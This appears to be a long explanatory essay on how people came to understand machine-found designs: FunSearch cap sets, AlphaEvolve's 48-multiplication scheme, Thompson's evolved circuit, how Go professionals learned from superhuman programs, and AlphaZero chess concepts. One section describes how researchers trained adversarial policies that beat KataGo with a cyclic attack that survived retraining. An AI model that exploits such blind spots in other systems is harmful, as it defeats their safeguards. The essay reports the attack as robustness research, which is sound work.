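FunSearch, a DeepMind system, pairs a large language model that rewrites short programs with an evaluator that runs and scores them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied it to cap sets. A cap set is a set of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line. Lines are defined in arithmetic modulo 3, so three different points lie on a line exactly when their values in each coordinate add up to a multiple of 3. The largest cap set in two dimensions has four of the nine points. Mathematicians know the largest size only up to six dimensions.

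The researchers wrote the outer program, which adds points one at a time, always choosing the allowed point with the highest priority. The language model rewrote only the function that assigns the priorities. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

The researchers then read the function and saw that it checked whether the same entry appeared at matching positions from the two ends of the list, which suggested a reflection. They used this to simplify the program by hand into an explicit construction, which has some features of the Hill cap, a known set of 112 points in six dimensions. They claimed only "a degree of understanding".

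Reading a second program helped the researchers more. They wanted a better lower bound on the cap-set capacity, which measures how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension. FunSearch first found a new way to combine small cap sets into large ones, which raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that the code treated 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They checked the result and found that rotating the coordinates within any group left it unchanged. They then limited FunSearch to constructions with this kind of symmetry. This made the search space much smaller, so the system could work in higher dimensions, and the bound rose to 2.2202.

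More than 80% of the improvement, 0.0018 out of 0.0022, came after people had read the code. Legibility did not reduce performance here, since understanding the first result led to a better one. The new lower bound is still far below the best upper bound, 2.756.

The answer was easier to explain because it was a program. The final construction contains 237,984 vectors, and a reader would have learned little from a list of them, but the program that generates them is a few lines long. FunSearch also favoured shorter programs when selecting examples for the language model. The same approach produced a readable rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. The rule usually puts an item in the fullest bin that has room only if the fit is very tight. Otherwise it picks a bin with more space, leaving a gap that a later item can fill. The discovery and its explanation came out in the same paper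 on 14 December 2023, so outsiders did not have to wait for the explanation.

### Matrix multiplication

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a scheme that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In May 2025 another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, found a 48-multiplication scheme that works for real and complex numbers.

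Such schemes are easy to verify because each is a list of products and instructions for adding them up. A computer can expand the list and compare all 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones. AlphaEvolve's scheme contained the imaginary unit, the square root of −1, and verification did not show whether it was necessary. Anyone who used the scheme on ordinary numbers would have had to do complex arithmetic, which takes more work than the scheme saves.

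*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave the answer a month later. A change of coordinates turns one correct scheme into another with the same number of multiplications, so every scheme belongs to a large family. The changes that leave a scheme as it was are its symmetries. The mathematicians took four symmetries of AlphaEvolve's scheme and two of its 48 products, and found coordinates in which all six involve only rational numbers. This led them to a version of the whole scheme without the imaginary unit. One of its products, for example, is (*a*<sub>13</sub> + *a*<sub>23</sub> − *a*<sub>33</sub> − *a*<sub>43</sub>)(*b*<sub>31</sub> − *b*<sub>41</sub> − *b*<sub>33</sub> + *b*<sub>43</sub>), which the scheme later divides by 2.

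Another group made the method more practical in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026). Their version needs 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, and works in any number system that allows division by 2. Two rounds of the improved form of Strassen's method take 49 multiplications and 165 additions, so the new scheme uses one fewer multiplication but 39 more of the other operations. If each entry is a block of numbers with *m* rows and columns, multiplying two blocks in the ordinary way takes about 2*m*<sup>3</sup> steps and adding them takes *m*<sup>2</sup>. The new scheme therefore takes fewer steps in total once *m* is above about 20, although this doesn't include the time a computer spends moving data.

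Mathematicians understand the 48-multiplication scheme fairly well by Naur's test, since they have modified and improved it. But they don't know a general principle that would predict the number 48 or determine whether 47 is possible.

Some follow-up work improved results without explaining them. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) used AlphaEvolve's schemes as starting points for another computer search, which makes small exchanges between products until one becomes unnecessary. It reduced the lowest known number of multiplications for several sizes, including from 74 to 73 for a 4×4 matrix times a 4×6 matrix. The new schemes are correct, but they also need explaining.

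*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) is about how the number of arithmetic operations grows for very large matrices. The formulas that turn a choice of parameters into a bound on this growth are explicit, and a reader can check them. But a good choice of parameters can be hard to interpret, so people may understand why the bound is valid without knowing why those parameters give the best one.

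### Thompson's tone discriminator

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used evolution to design a circuit on a real chip, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a grid of small logic cells that a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the circuit, which had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. Thompson allowed it 100 cells and no clock. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary, and many people thought the task impossible.

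Thompson began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the tones, and scored the output. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and mutation and recombination produced the other 49. By about generation 4,100 the circuit appeared to work perfectly. The run took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, he first traced every path that could reach the output and set aside the cells that had none. Next a program fixed cells at constant values, one at a time, and kept each change that did no harm, until only 32 cells remained unfixed. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse, and fixing one of them ruined it. They must have influenced their neighbours in some way the wiring diagram doesn't show, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic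 coupling.

The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked over the roughly 10°C range it had experienced during evolution. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, but another 100 generations of evolution restored it.

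A later physical analysis, published in 1999, got further. The researchers drew the circuit as ordinary logic gates and divided it into three parts. They found that whenever the input was high, all the circuit's feedback loops settled within tens of nanoseconds and then stayed inactive. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low again, the output correctly showed how long the input had been high, so the circuit was somehow timing a period when it was inactive.

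They checked this in several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They built a detector on the chip for signals too short to see from outside, and it detected none. They also simulated the circuit with many different delays and rebuilt it from separate components, but neither version could tell the tones apart.

They also went back to the first ancestor that had responded to frequency. After each pulse it oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. The change that had given it this ability did not alter the logic diagram. From this and their simulations, they worked out how two parts of the final circuit turn the third part's oscillation into a steady output. They found that the unconnected cells lie beside or on the paths between the parts and adjust the delays on those paths.

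But they could not find what stores the length of the pulse. They ruled out heat, circulating signals and several other candidates. Their best guess was that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

The methods that worked on Lion failed here because the written design omits part of what makes the circuit work. Thompson's 1,800 bits specify only the switch settings for a particular piece of silicon, whereas Lion's code contains everything that determines its behaviour. The bits come to 225 bytes, about the length of Lion's code, so a short design is not always quick to explain.

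The partial explanation was still useful. Engineers worry that a circuit with so many feedback loops might run normally for months and then suddenly misbehave. The researchers didn't know how the timing works, but their analysis showed that such a failure is very unlikely because each high half-cycle of the input resets the whole circuit.

After that, the evidence became harder to get. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) reports that the manufacturer, Xilinx, discontinued the chip family. Its successors used undocumented or encrypted formats, so researchers could no longer evolve circuits on them directly. Other writers blamed the method, which was slow and hard to scale, but Whitley and colleagues think the loss of the chip did more to stop the work. When they loaded the same simple oscillator onto four modern chips of one model, its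 frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 megahertz. A circuit that relies on exact delays could therefore still fail on another chip of the same model. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* later reported a new tone discriminator on that modern model. This repeats Thompson's achievement, but the new circuit may not handle timing the same way his did.

### Wireless chips and the four colour theorem

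Engineers at Princeton described their wireless chips in *Nature Communications* in 2024. There seems to be no published explanation for the layouts' performance that would let another engineer design similar ones by hand. The physics is better understood than in Thompson's case, because the equations of electromagnetism describe how a known metal shape handles radio waves. But an engineer who can calculate what a shape does may still not know why it works well.

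Engineers can use a machine-found design without knowing why it works. In *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface*, engineers trained a neural network to predict how a patterned surface would respond to electromagnetic waves, then used a search program with those predictions to find patterns with the response they wanted. They built and measured three surfaces with different functions. Measurement can confirm that each surface works, and the network predicts the effect of a change, but neither gives the engineers a principle they can apply without the network.

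The four colour theorem is a different kind of case, because people devised the argument and a computer did the part that was too long for them. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that every map contains at least one arrangement of regions from a fixed list. They then used a computer to show that each arrangement on the list is reducible, which means that if a certain smaller map can be coloured with four colours, so can the original. There can therefore be no smallest map that needs five colours, because the smaller map would need five too.

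Appel and Haken's list had well over a thousand arrangements. In the 1990s, Neil Robertson and three colleagues reduced it to 633. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a proof checker verified in full. Mathematicians can now trust the four color theorem and follow the proof's strategy, but many would like a reason that doesn't depend on hundreds of separate cases, and nobody has found one.

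People have still learned enough to improve the argument. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) proves that a large map contains many reducible arrangements, or short cycles that serve the same purpose, none of which touch. The older proofs guaranteed only one, so an algorithm based on them had to search the map again after each simplification, and its running time grew with the square of the number of regions, *n*. The new algorithm simplifies many places at once and shrinks the map by a constant factor in each round, so its running time grows only as *n* log *n*. For a million regions, *n*<sup>2</sup> is a trillion and *n* log *n* is about 20 million. The mathematicians proved this stronger theorem without a short explanation of why four colours are enough.

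### The lags compared

Each lag in the table starts at the first public report if the date of discovery is unknown. A lag is open if people still lack the explanation they were looking for, even if they have part of it.

| Design | First reported | Used before explained? | Explanation | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaDev's sorting routines | January 2022 | No | Developers' readable code; mechanism | Over by the April 2022 merge |
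| Lion | February 2023 | Yes | Texas group; mechanism and a reusable principle | 8 months |
| FunSearch's cap sets | December 2023 | No | Its own developers; mechanism and a reusable symmetry | None visible |
| AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme | May 2025 | No known use | Outside mathematicians; symmetries and a rational version | 1 month |
| Thompson's circuit | 1996 | No | Physical analysis; part of the mechanism | Open after 30 years |
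| Princeton's wireless chips | 2024 | No known use | No principle published | Open after about 2 years |
| Four colour theorem | 1976 | Yes, in mathematics | Fully verified; no short proof | Open after 50 years |

The designs that have been explained took only a few months on average, but this average excludes the designs still unexplained, which have taken longest. The median for all seven is probably Lion's eight months. Neither figure is a good forecast for the next machine-found design, because these seven are not a random sample.

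Explained designs are more likely to appear on such a list because a successful explanation gives researchers something to publish, while a failed attempt often goes unrecorded. Suppose that search programs produce 100 designs and people explain 20 of them within a year. If researchers write about all 20 but only 10 of the other 80, two-thirds of the published designs will have an explanation, although the true share is one-fifth.

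Researchers also choose which designs to put forward. The search that produced Lion found other new optimizers, some with better regularization, which helps a network cope with new data. Chen, Liang and colleagues chose Lion for its performance, low memory use and simplicity, and its simplicity probably made it easier to explain. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that only four of 140 FunSearch runs found the 512-point cap set. Someone who reads only the winning program can't tell how readable the programs from the other 136 runs were.

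An evolved optimizer may be a more typical case. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a rule that uses signs, as Lion does, along with parts of Adam, the method on which AdamW is based. The rule omits Adam's correction for running averages that start at zero and instead takes small steps at the beginning of training. The paper suggests that the two devices do the same job, so one is enough. It also suggests that the rule's short memory of past gradients may suit the 500-step runs used in the search. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper offers them only as possibilities. If they were counted as an explanation, the lag between discovery and explanation would be zero, because they appeared in the same paper as the rule.

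Few of these designs could have caused harm while they were unexplained. Thompson intended his circuit as a first research step, and an error in a cap set would have hurt nobody. Lion is the only one that a company is known to have used in a product before there was a theory of it, and Google could test each model that Lion trained before relying on it. So the cases give some idea of how long an explanation can take, but they are almost no help in estimating *r*, the monthly harm from using an opaque design in the meantime.

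## What Go players learned from superhuman programs

In the cases above, a few specialists did the explaining, but in the board game Go a whole profession tried to learn from machines. Once programs could beat them, professionals had good reason to study how the programs played. Professionals have recorded their games move by move for centuries, and researchers have used those records to measure how much the players learned and when.

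In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to enclose more of the board than the other, and a player captures stones by surrounding them completely.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, chose moves using a tree search guided by neural networks, much as AlphaDev later chose instructions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of network. The policy network gives every legal move a probability, and was trained first on games between human experts and then by playing against itself. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. The search starts with the most probable moves and returns most often to those that lead to good positions. The program then plays the move that the search visited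 most often. An engineer can print out the moves and replies that the search considered, but the search doesn't produce a reason for the move it chose.

### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played Black against Lee Sedol in the second game of their match in Seoul. On move 37, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a single white stone on the fourth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent towards the edge. The opponent gains territory there, while the attacker gains influence, the effect of stones on the open board around them. A shoulder hit is normally played one line closer to the edge, and on the fifth line it seemed to give White too much territory.

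Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, placed the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else. He apparently thought someone had entered the move wrongly, according to a viewer in the forum discussion *what was so great about move 37*. Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. He lost the game, and the match by four games to one.

After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. That number measures how unusual the move was and doesn't show that it was good. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won.

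Players had an account of the move within a day. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, connected it with two earlier black moves at the bottom of the board, one of which professionals would usually have played much later. The shoulder hit made those stones work together, and Black ended up with about 10 points of territory there. This explains what the move achieved in that game, but not when to try a similar move in another.

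The main developer of KataGo, a stronger open-source program, doubts that anyone could put such a rule into words. In the same forum discussion, he describes the move as an intuitive judgement about which shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves. The move involves no complicated tactics. A recent KataGo policy network gives it a probability of about 25% before any search, and the estimated chance of winning hardly changes when Black plays it. Black had other moves about as good. In 2019 AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* reported that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

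AlphaGo's figure of 1 in 10,000 was an estimate of how likely a human was to play move 37, while KataGo's 25% came from a network that learned to predict good moves from its own games, so the rise does not show that people came to understand the move. KataGo's developer thinks that today's professionals may well have a different feeling for such positions, but that they got it mostly from practice and not from reasons they could state. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a paper on teaching a program's chess concepts to grandmasters, uses move 37 as its main example of knowledge that only a machine has. KataGo's developer sees the move as one end of a continuum, since a top professional might also find a move that strong amateurs would never consider.

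Other AlphaGo ideas were easier to explain. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes the program's new way of invading a corner early in the game. The invader plays on the 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges. This had always secured the corner, but players avoided it in the opening because the textbook sequence included exchanges that gave the opponent a lot of influence. AlphaGo left those exchanges out. The invader still gained territory, gave up only moderate influence, and could later escape along the side or finish the sequence. By April 2017, when the article was published, at least one professional had tried this in an official game.

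Baker and Fan also explained a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line from the edge, which players are traditionally taught to avoid. The stones enclosed only four points of territory, but they kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo then wore down White's influence from above and below.

Both explanations use ordinary Go terms, and other players could use the corner invasion in their own games. However, Baker and Fan were explaining moves from a program that nearly always won. It is easy to find merit in any such move, so whether players improved is a better test.

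### What the records show

*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) examined 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. For each position, the study used Leela Zero, an open-source program of AlphaGo's type, to choose a move and estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. Estimates of 52% and 49%, for example, give a gap of three percentage points. The average gap was 3.52 points and the median was 1.68, so a minority of poor moves pulled the average up.

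The gap barely changed after AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, but it fell clearly after Leela Zero became public on 25 October 2017. Almost all the improvement came in each player's first 50 moves, and moves 51 to 140 were no better than before. The researchers suggest that the middle of a game is too complicated, and varies too much from one game to the next, for players to learn much from examples.

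A later, larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), covered 5.86 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. The researchers scored each move as 100 minus the gap between it and KataGo's choice. Because the earlier study had found most of the learning near the start of the game, they looked only at the first 60 moves, counting both players. To their surprise, decision quality was almost flat for 66 years. It then rose after 2016 and 2017.

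They also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that made the sequence of moves so far different from every earlier game in the database. This move tends to come later as a database grows, because more sequences have already appeared. After 2016 and 2017, it began to come earlier.

Their regression estimates how the quality of these novel moves changed compared with other moves. The values in the table are sums of the regression coefficients, in percentage points, with the quality of other moves before superhuman programs set at zero.

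| Type of move | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |

A player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.60 percentage points per move would add about 18 points to KataGo's estimate of the player's chance of winning against an opponent who had not improved. The benefit would probably be smaller in a real game. KataGo's developer points out that people make such large errors later that a small opening advantage affects their results much less than it affects a program's.

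Novel moves improved almost twice as much as other moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites the study as showing that people improved by breaking away from traditional strategies, but the table gives that account only limited support. Even after the change, novel moves were on average slightly worse than others. Only one of the 60 moves in each game is novel, so the extra improvement of 0.51 points adds less than 0.01 to the average. Departing early from known sequences might still lead players into positions they handle better, but the regression doesn't test this. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

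Choi, Kim and colleagues found a similar rise in quality in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021; published in a journal in 2025), which compared about 750,000 moves from before and after the first public release of a Go program that used AI. According to *Computers and chess masters*, quality was steady until early 2017, rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

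Professionals' first moves changed much less. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. He found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disturbance in the choice of opening moves, and that strategic diversity has recently fallen. This is consistent with the increase in novelty, because players can begin with the same few moves as everyone else and still leave the known sequences by move 8 instead of move 12.

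Beheim thinks people and programs were already converging. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that replayed 300 years of human games with an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. The algorithm's choices matched human moves more and more often over the centuries, with a steep rise from 2017. Players may have found the programs easier to learn from because much of what they already knew was right.

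### Whether players needed win rates and variations

Shin and colleagues concluded in a 2021 study that players learned little from AlphaGo's moves alone, and that they improved once they could see how a program reached its decisions. AlphaGo's published games showed only where it had placed its stones, so players discussing the reasons for its moves had to guess. With Leela Zero, they could choose any position and see the candidate moves, an estimated chance of winning for each, and the continuation the program found best.

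Professionals felt they were learning from AlphaGo by April 2017, when Baker and Fan quoted Zhou Ruiyang, a former world champion, as saying that after AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore". Yet the Korean records show hardly any improvement in players' decisions between AlphaGo's victory and October 2017. Players can evidently adopt a machine's ideas enthusiastically before they know how to use them well.

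South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Shin and colleagues used this to form a comparison group of players whose service kept them from the programs for at least six months. Those players' gap stayed roughly level after Leela Zero came out, with a significant change in only one month, while the gap narrowed for players who had access. A direct statistical comparison of the two groups gave the same result.

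The comparison with soldiers makes it less likely that a general trend in Go caused the improvement, but soldiers lacked more than the programs. They could play in at most one tournament a month and had little time to study or to discuss new ideas with other professionals. With a full schedule of games and lessons but no program, they might have improved by learning from opponents who had one. The comparison therefore shows the effect of being away from professional Go in those years, and lacking the programs was only part of that.

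It is also uncertain when the improvement began. Choi and colleagues date it from the release of a free program in early 2017, whereas the Korean study dates it from the release of Leela Zero several months later. DeepMind published its AlphaGo Zero paper in the same month that Leela Zero was released, and the paper gave players more games to study. Ideas from AlphaGo's earlier games could also have taken a year or more to spread. Comparing averages before and after a date cannot separate these causes, since all of them would have improved play by 2018.

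Even if Leela Zero was responsible for players' improvement, it gave them both win rates with variations and an assessment of any move within moments. KataGo's developer guesses that the fast, consistent feedback mattered more than any large change in strategy. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving one group of players only a score for each move and another group the score and the program's variations. The professional records contain no such comparison.

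Calling this display the program's "reasoning processes", as the 2021 paper does, is also an overstatement. A variation shows what is likely to happen if Black plays at a certain point, but not why the value network rates the final position at 54%. A strong player can often explain the position, as Kierulf did for move 37, but that explanation may not describe how the network arrived at its number.

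Players could also have memorised the programs' openings. The 2023 study by Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice. The quality of these moves rose too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had left every known sequence, yet players also made better decisions from move 21 to move 50.
- Players improved in their replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence would have run out.
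- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before superhuman programs arrived. Novel moves still came earlier afterwards, so players weren't simply copying sequences that programs tend to play against each other.

Together, these tests make it unlikely that professionals only recited whole openings, but they do less to rule out memorisation of smaller pieces. Many standard sequences take place in one corner, so a player can use a memorised one at move 30 on a board that nobody has seen before. A player may also have learned a move from Leela Zero that KataGo ranks second, which would score well but count as different from KataGo's choice. If corner patterns were an important part of the learning, one would expect the Korean finding that improvement was confined to each player's first 50 moves, although other explanations also fit it.

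All these studies measure human play by a program's estimates. A player who starts to share KataGo's preferences will get better scores, even where those preferences are wrong. This probably matters little for ordinary openings, where KataGo is far stronger than any person. But KataGo misjudges some positions so badly that an amateur could do better.

### The attack on KataGo

Players had been studying KataGo's suggestions for about three years when *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to beat the program. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a second program that was rewarded for winning against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It therefore learned whatever worked against KataGo, even if a good human player would have refuted it.

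The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that made KataGo superhuman. A later version of the adversary could beat KataGo even when KataGo used ten million visits per move, so deeper search did not remove the vulnerability.

The most effective strategy is the cyclic attack. Roughly, the adversary keeps a small group of stones alive, lets KataGo surround it with a connected loop, and then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo keeps rating the loop as safe and plays elsewhere. By the time its estimate changes, it can no longer save the stones, and losing such a large group usually loses the game.

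A search had found a strategy that beat KataGo, and people quickly understood it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. By Naur's test he understood the strategy well, since he could adapt it to different opponents during play. Nobody understood KataGo itself that well, although anyone could download, inspect and run it.

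KataGo's developers tried to repair the flaw by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that, after further training, the researchers' adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move. In February 2024 the developers added positions from this new attack and from another kind of exploit. The researchers then trained the adversary again. Using a larger, more oblong loop, it won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits a move.

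These win rates are lower than the original 97%, so the extra training had made KataGo harder to beat, but it hadn't taught the network the general rule about loops that a person would learn after losing once or twice. According to the paper, a human can easily handle all the positions involved. The researchers also tried training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but each lost to a newly trained adversary, usually through another form of the cyclic attack.

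Researchers had run millions of professional moves through KataGo, but these could not easily have exposed the flaw, because professionals don't build these loops against each other. Explanations of KataGo's good moves would not have helped either. A student might learn from KataGo exactly when to invade a corner without learning anything about how its network decides whether a group is alive. Finding out where a system will fail requires examining the system itself or searching for failures directly, as the adversary did.

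The attack also shows how misleading a record of safe use can be. In the van example, *r* was the monthly harm from a routine that nobody understood. An engineer who estimated the equivalent for KataGo from its games before 2022 would have put it near zero. Once someone looked for a weakness, the program lost nearly every game to the attack. Losing at Go does no harm, but a similar weakness in a system that screens payments for fraud would.

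Within about two years of being able to practise with superhuman programs, professional Go players were making better decisions in the opening. They then levelled off, still well below the programs, and what they had gained was largely a practical skill whose principles they could not state. Conditions for learning were unusually good, since the rules never changed, a mistake meant only a lost game, and thousands of experts could consult a free program as often as they liked. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare example of machine-found strategies changing how people solve problems. In other fields, even this much improvement may take longer, and people would still be unable to predict where the machine will go wrong.

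## Experiments in explaining a trained system after the fact

Go professionals learned from programs' moves and displayed win rates. Researchers have instead studied the inner workings of trained networks, including a chess program, small networks that do arithmetic, and language models. They also tested many of their explanations, so these experiments give a better idea than game records do of how much explaining a system after the fact can achieve.

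### AlphaZero's chess concepts

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could find many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. A journal published the study in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

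When AlphaZero examines a position, each layer of its network turns the board into a list of numbers called activations. The researchers worked with two late layers, each with 16,384 activations. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, defined by a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

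To find these directions, the researchers used AlphaZero's tree search, which contains the line of play it selects and lines it rejects. They computed weights that scored the selected line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step, while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible. This tends to leave most weights at zero. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 in the selected line and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 in a rejected one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 give scores of 0.9 and 0.4, so the second activation is enough to tell the lines apart. The actual weights had to satisfy many such conditions at once.

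The researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, since these were more likely to be complex. They then applied two filters:

- A concept had to be teachable. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples, tested it on the rest, and compared it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
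- A concept had to be new. The researchers checked whether they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters. The novelty filter compares a concept only with recorded games, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely play might also pass it.

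Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. The puzzles were positions in which a concept's direction separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. In the first phase, the grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, the grandmaster saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and in the third, tried to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. They never named the concepts or described them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

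| Grandmaster | Solved before instruction | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The journal gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16 but not for 7 of 15. It also reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. With those results, an ordinary standard error across concepts cannot be below about 0.32. The improvement is still larger than chance would usually produce, but it is less certain than the published figure suggests.

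The study also had no control group of grandmasters who attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between, or who studied solutions from unrelated positions instead. The researchers acknowledge that the solutions may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players. They had trained a copy of the computer student on random positions to separate learning a concept from general improvement. They could have made the same comparison with people if they had found enough grandmasters.

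*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a suitable design for a simpler chess lesson, on forks and pins. All learners saw recommended moves. Some received no explanation, some a placebic explanation, which looks like a reason but gives no useful information, and some an explanation they could act on.

The grandmasters seem to have learned a feel for certain plans. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then moved the bishop to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, and several moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before instruction and two afterwards.

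The players could discuss individual moves. One explained that a queen move in another puzzle, which the player called "not natural", stopped a black knight, protected a pawn and prepared a later advance. But the researchers, who wrote the description of the concept, admit that it is not clear what its puzzles have in common. Their best summary was that the concept exploits an opponent's weaknesses and often improves the placement of one's own pieces, which is also true of much good chess. The researchers suspect that people have fixed habits about which ideas suit a position, while AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of its pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Like the Go professionals, the grandmasters seem to have gained some skill without being able to state a principle behind it.

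A direction may also track a narrower concept than the one people have in mind. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) looked for human concepts in another chess network, then repeated the test on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for recognising a well-placed knight, and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre, which has the same geometry in both games. So the directions probably captured part of each concept along with some familiar arrangements of pieces.

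### A small network that researchers explained completely

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the steps of a network's computation from its weights and activations. Their clearest success is with modular addition. With modulus 7, for example, the count returns to 0 after 6, so 5 + 4 = 2.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised those sums and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

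Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and gets the answer from the resulting angle. For 5 + 4 with modulus 7, the number 5 becomes 5/7 of a full turn and 4 becomes 4/7. Together they make 9/7 of a turn, which points in the same direction as 2/7, so the answer is 2.

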